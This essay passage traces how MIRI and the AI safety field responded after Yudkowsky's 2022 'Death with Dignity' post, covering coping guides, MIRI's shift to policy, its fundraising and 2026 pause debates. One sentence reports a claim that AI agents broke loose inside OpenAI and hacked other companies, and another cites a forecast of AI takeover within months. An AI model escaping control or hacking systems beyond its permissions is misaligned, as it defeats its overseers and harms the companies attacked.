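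People in AI safety soon started writing guides of their own. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* appeared on 13 April 2022, twelve days after Yudkowsky's post, on the same online forum, LessWrong. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a compilation of resources, followed in spring 2023, and *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* in April 2025. All three link to Ladish's post.

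The timing of the first guide suggests that somebody saw an urgent need for it that month. The compilation came out after ChatGPT had made many more people think about powerful AI, so its readers may have been upset more by the technology than by anything Yudkowsky wrote. By the summer of 2026, the first two guides had 247 and 271 points on LessWrong, and the third had 48. The scores suggest that the early guides met a demand, but they don't show that anyone felt better after reading them. The lower score in 2025 could mean that people were coping better or that they had seen similar advice before.

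### MIRI's change of direction

MIRI's leaders had lost faith in their research well before "Death with Dignity". In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main effort. MIRI began scaling back its alignment research around then. Its yearly spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, and fell to $5.4 million in 2022.

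Most of the decline therefore can't be an effect of "Death with Dignity". More likely, the failure of MIRI's research helped produce the post. A MIRI employee wrote years later that one ambitious research push had been "absolutely the right bet", even though it had come to essentially nothing. That is a healthy way to look back on a failed project, and it is close to the attitude Yudkowsky wanted from people who expected to fail.

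Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, explained in an update for 2024 that MIRI had changed its strategy in 2023 and would now put policy and communications ahead of research. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Until recently, he wrote, such an agreement had looked so difficult that MIRI had placed more hope in alignment research, even though researchers had made little progress.

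Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had become even more pessimistic about finding a technical solution in time, and the public was more receptive than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and for a week his article was the magazine's most visited page. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also warned the public about AI. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

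Bourgon found "a glimmer of hope" in this, but he still thought policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity. MIRI chose them because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

MIRI stated its aim more bluntly in the communications strategy it published later in 2024. It wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In the meantime, it asked governments and companies to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects if they later decided to. Advisers had told MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic and save credibility for when it mattered. MIRI decided against this, partly because many people at more cautious organisations agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public.

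The strategy also shows how much MIRI depended on Yudkowsky, who had written in 2022 about burning himself out. Its staff were already short of his "time, energy, and endurance", so they planned to look for other spokespeople. An organisation in that position has good reason to rely less on its founder, regardless of how likely he thinks success is.

A MIRI staff member added a dissenting note to the 2024 update, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that MIRI should aim more of it at regulators and at decision-makers in AI companies. An outside commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would succeed in "dissuading people from doing technical research". This is a version of the complaint that pessimists move to less useful work. Whether it is right depends on whether alignment researchers could have finished in time without a halt, and MIRI and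 its critics disagree about that.

MIRI's output grew, and in September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. MIRI's communications team then had about seven full-time members, including both authors. A separate team worked on how governments could enforce a halt and drafted an international agreement. MIRI still supported a little technical alignment research.

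MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the institute had published an opinion piece in The Hill urging the United States to lead a global halt, and its governance team had six new papers due at a machine-learning conference. It had also started AI StopWatch, a daily news service that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hopes people who come for the ordinary news will become more willing to consider its long-term warnings.

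### How much of the 2022 stance survived

The April 2022 post opened by claiming that survival was unattainable. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that the default outcome is lethal "but the situation is not hopeless", because nobody has built superintelligence yet and people can still prevent its creation. The forecast did change, but less than it appears to have, since a MIRI colleague had explained in 2022 that figures like "0%" were loose wording, and Bourgon had expressed only faint hope.

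MIRI's view of politics changed more. By 2024 its main work was getting people to listen to its warnings about AI. Two years earlier, in "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky had written that the danger "isn't primarily a social-political problem, of just getting people to listen". He expected that if DeepMind and Anthropic both listened and stopped, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world about a year later.

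But MIRI kept the reasoning about Facebook. If any one company can cause the disaster, persuading only the most cautious companies to stop will just delay it, so MIRI wants everyone to stop together. Its governance team compared four ways the world might respond to AI that is on course to surpass people. According to MIRI's 2026 summary, the team concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

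MIRI also continued to speak as plainly as Yudkowsky had recommended. The 2024 strategy describes its method as "simply telling the truth as we know it". MIRI's staff still prefer long shots. The employee who defended the failed research push told potential donors that MIRI wants to be free to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, and that donors who want to buy a known product should send MIRI less of their money.

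MIRI's turn to politics fits Yudkowsky's advice to stay ready for a miracle. He had been too pessimistic about the public, and MIRI had savings, staff and a long record of warnings to draw on.

This counts in favour of the stance, but less than MIRI's supporters might think. An organisation less certain that nobody would listen might have tried talking to the public years earlier. MIRI came close to acknowledging this in its 2024 strategy, where it wrote that many people who knew about the danger had largely kept silent or talked only to insiders, and asked them to try telling their friends and families. Some of them may have kept quiet because they believed warnings were useless, but without giving any they couldn't find out whether people would have listened.

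The slogan caused MIRI trouble too. Nearly two years after the April Fools' Day post of 2022, people who followed MIRI closely were still arguing about whether it had given up. When Bourgon announced the new strategy, one commenter welcomed it as "merely pessimistic", in contrast to the earlier "resignation to death". The commenter later apologised for the tone, but left the comment up because more readers had agreed with it than disagreed, and thought MIRI should know that. Someone else replied that the 2022 post had been "needlessly confusing" but not dishonest.

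By 2026, MIRI's leaders sounded quite different from when Yudkowsky had told people to focus on dying well. That September, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's anniversary with a post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They gave away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" and called for "all hands on deck". Yudkowsky might say that fighting was always part of dying well, and by his definition of dignity it was. Still, AI_WAIFU, who had protested in 2022 that "death with dignity" felt like giving up, would probably prefer "all hands on deck".

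Readers of the 2022 post tended to confuse MIRI's goal, its forecast, and how much its staff rely on hope to keep working. MIRI never gave up the goal of survival, and its forecast became somewhat less bleak. Its public appeals now encourage people to hope for success, which Yudkowsky had warned them against, but the appeals don't show how much MIRI's staff depend on that hope themselves.

### Donors, staff and the wider field

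A shortage of money would be one sign that pessimism had driven supporters away. In December 2025, MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025). It did not know how many past donors to alignment research would pay for public warnings.

MIRI's 2025 fundraiser raised about $3.4 million, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026). Just over $1.8 million came from individual donors, and the rest was a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI missed its target by more than two-fifths, yet this was the most successful fundraiser in its history. In early 2026 an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together, the donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

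| MIRI's finances | Amount |
|---|---|
| Spending in 2020, the highest year from 2019 to 2024 | $7.7 million |
| Spending in 2022, the lowest | $5.4 million |
| Expected spending in 2025 | $7.1 million |
| Median budget projection for 2026 | $8 million |
| Individual donations in the 2025 fundraiser | $1.8 million |
| Further gifts in early 2026 | $12.9 million |

Of the fundraiser's roughly 350 donors, 195 were new and gave 38% of the individual donations, while 155 had given before and gave the other 62%. So MIRI was attracting new supporters nearly four years after the post, and had kept some old ones. These figures don't include the donors who left, and the new donors had many possible reasons to give, including the book, which had come out three months earlier. MIRI thought the fall in cryptocurrency prices might have reduced gifts from donors who own cryptocurrency.

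The large gifts are even weaker evidence about morale in general, because two people provided most of the money. If Moskovitz had decided differently, MIRI's finances would look much weaker, but the mood of everyone else in AI safety would be the same.

MIRI also had trouble hiring, but pessimism doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. In 2024 it wanted communications staff who wrote extremely well, used only valid arguments and shared its view of the danger. It found plenty of people with one or two of these qualities but very few with all three. By late 2025 it wanted to hire people to follow AI news, maintain relations with allies and measure which arguments worked. The last job matters because MIRI had admitted that it had trouble telling which of its efforts were effective.

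In the rest of the field, the post's effect on recruitment is almost impossible to separate from the effects of events in the following year. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been giving large sums to AI safety, went bankrupt in November 2022. Some people who had planned their work around that money lost it, and it became harder to pay AI safety researchers. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of the same month, which made more people want to work on AI safety. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and then came the public warnings that had encouraged Bourgon.

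A change in the growth rate of alignment research after the post would not by itself show how the post affected recruitment. Suppose the number of alignment researchers grew by 20% in the year before the post and by 40% in the year after. ChatGPT could account for all of the extra growth, and the post might even have reduced it. If growth had slowed instead, the loss of FTX's money could explain the slowdown as well as the post could.

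The seven months between the post and these two events would be the best period to study. A researcher could compare applications to training programmes from those months with applications from the same months of 2021, and ask the applicants why they applied. Even this comparison would be hard to interpret, because FTX's founders were paying for new AI safety projects during those months, and a programme with more money can advertise more and accept more people. The researcher would also need to find people who had considered applying, read the post, and decided not to.

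### "Nobody's going to listen"

Yudkowsky also predicted in the post that a few people would understand why training an AI to appear friendly does not make it friendly, but that "nobody's going to listen to those people, in the end". He expected more comforting voices to drown them out. People can now begin to check this prediction.

As a prediction about public attention, this was wrong. By late 2025, MIRI's staff found that strangers and friends knew much more about the danger than before and took it more seriously. MIRI has an interest in believing this, but ticket sales also suggest that the public was curious. *The AI Doc*, a documentary that MIRI promotes to alert people to the risk, sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days in cinemas, according to MIRI. That is more than an average documentary sells in its whole run, but still a small audience for a warning about extinction.

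Politicians were paying attention too, although few had acted. In January 2026, Congressman Brad Sherman displayed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the chambers of Congress. In April, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an online forum on the existential threat of AI. According to MIRI, he said there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate. He ended more hopefully, pointing to past cooperation on nuclear weapons and pandemics.

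AI companies moved further towards supporting a slowdown than Yudkowsky's post suggested they would. In June 2026 Anthropic supported giving the world a way to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI development, which MIRI welcomed. By the autumn, heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible industry-wide slowdown, and MIRI declared that "the global conversation on AI has begun".

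On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. According to *AI #197*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also set out five things that AI legislation should include.

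In Yudkowsky's 2022 example, managers hear an uncertain warning and carry on because their competitors are close behind. Anthropic also had close competitors, and it delayed its training run without even a specific warning. This is evidence that competition does not always prevent voluntary delay.

Six weeks is very little time, though, and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. Yudkowsky had imagined two companies backing off altogether, and thought even that would gain the world only about a year.

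He had also hedged his prediction with the words "in the end", so people who listened in 2026 and later lost interest would not prove him wrong. He had added that listening wouldn't be enough, because a less cautious company would go ahead anyway. That second claim matters more for survival, and AI researchers were still arguing about it in November 2026.

The writer Scott Alexander had argued against asking one company to pause alone. Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* by defending a more limited kind of pause. A leading company would stop its research on new capabilities, define the pause in whatever way suited its own teams, and move the affected staff to alignment and products. The pause would be meant to lead other companies to stop too, and if it didn't, the company would start training again. Yudkowsky, by contrast, assumed that a company that backs off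 affects the others only by letting them catch up.

Nobody knows whether competitors would also pause. Irving himself noted that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do. A company would have to judge, perhaps within weeks, whether a competitor's vague promise counted as a pause. If no competitor pauses, Yudkowsky's claim about Facebook will look right in substance, even if a different company is the one that goes ahead.

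The people who started listening by 2026 also had many reasons unrelated to the post. AI systems had become far more capable, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in protest. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents had started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and hacking other companies in July. Yudkowsky may have contributed through his book, his interviews and two decades of earlier warnings, but it would be very hard to show that the post contributed too.

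### Worse forecasts and better spirits

In talks and an interview in November 2026, Paul Christiano, long one of the more hopeful alignment researchers, said that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). If bleak forecasts reliably destroyed morale, morale in AI safety should have been very low that month.

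Some probably were, but Mowshowitz was not. He had covered Christiano's warning in detail, and on Thanksgiving he wrote that he was thankful for everyone "increasingly rallying to fight the good fight", and thankful that people were not dead yet, "nor do we yet seem doomed" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*). He had just returned from a holiday with friends, which may have improved his mood.

He is one writer with a large audience and influence over where a good deal of money goes, so he had more reason than most to feel that his work mattered. His case still shows that someone can feel more determined after hearing a frightening forecast from a person they trust, at least when many other people have started to help. In April 2022, Yudkowsky had asked his readers to keep going when they expected almost no one to join them. That is much harder to do, and the readers who found it too hard are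 the least likely to have written about it.
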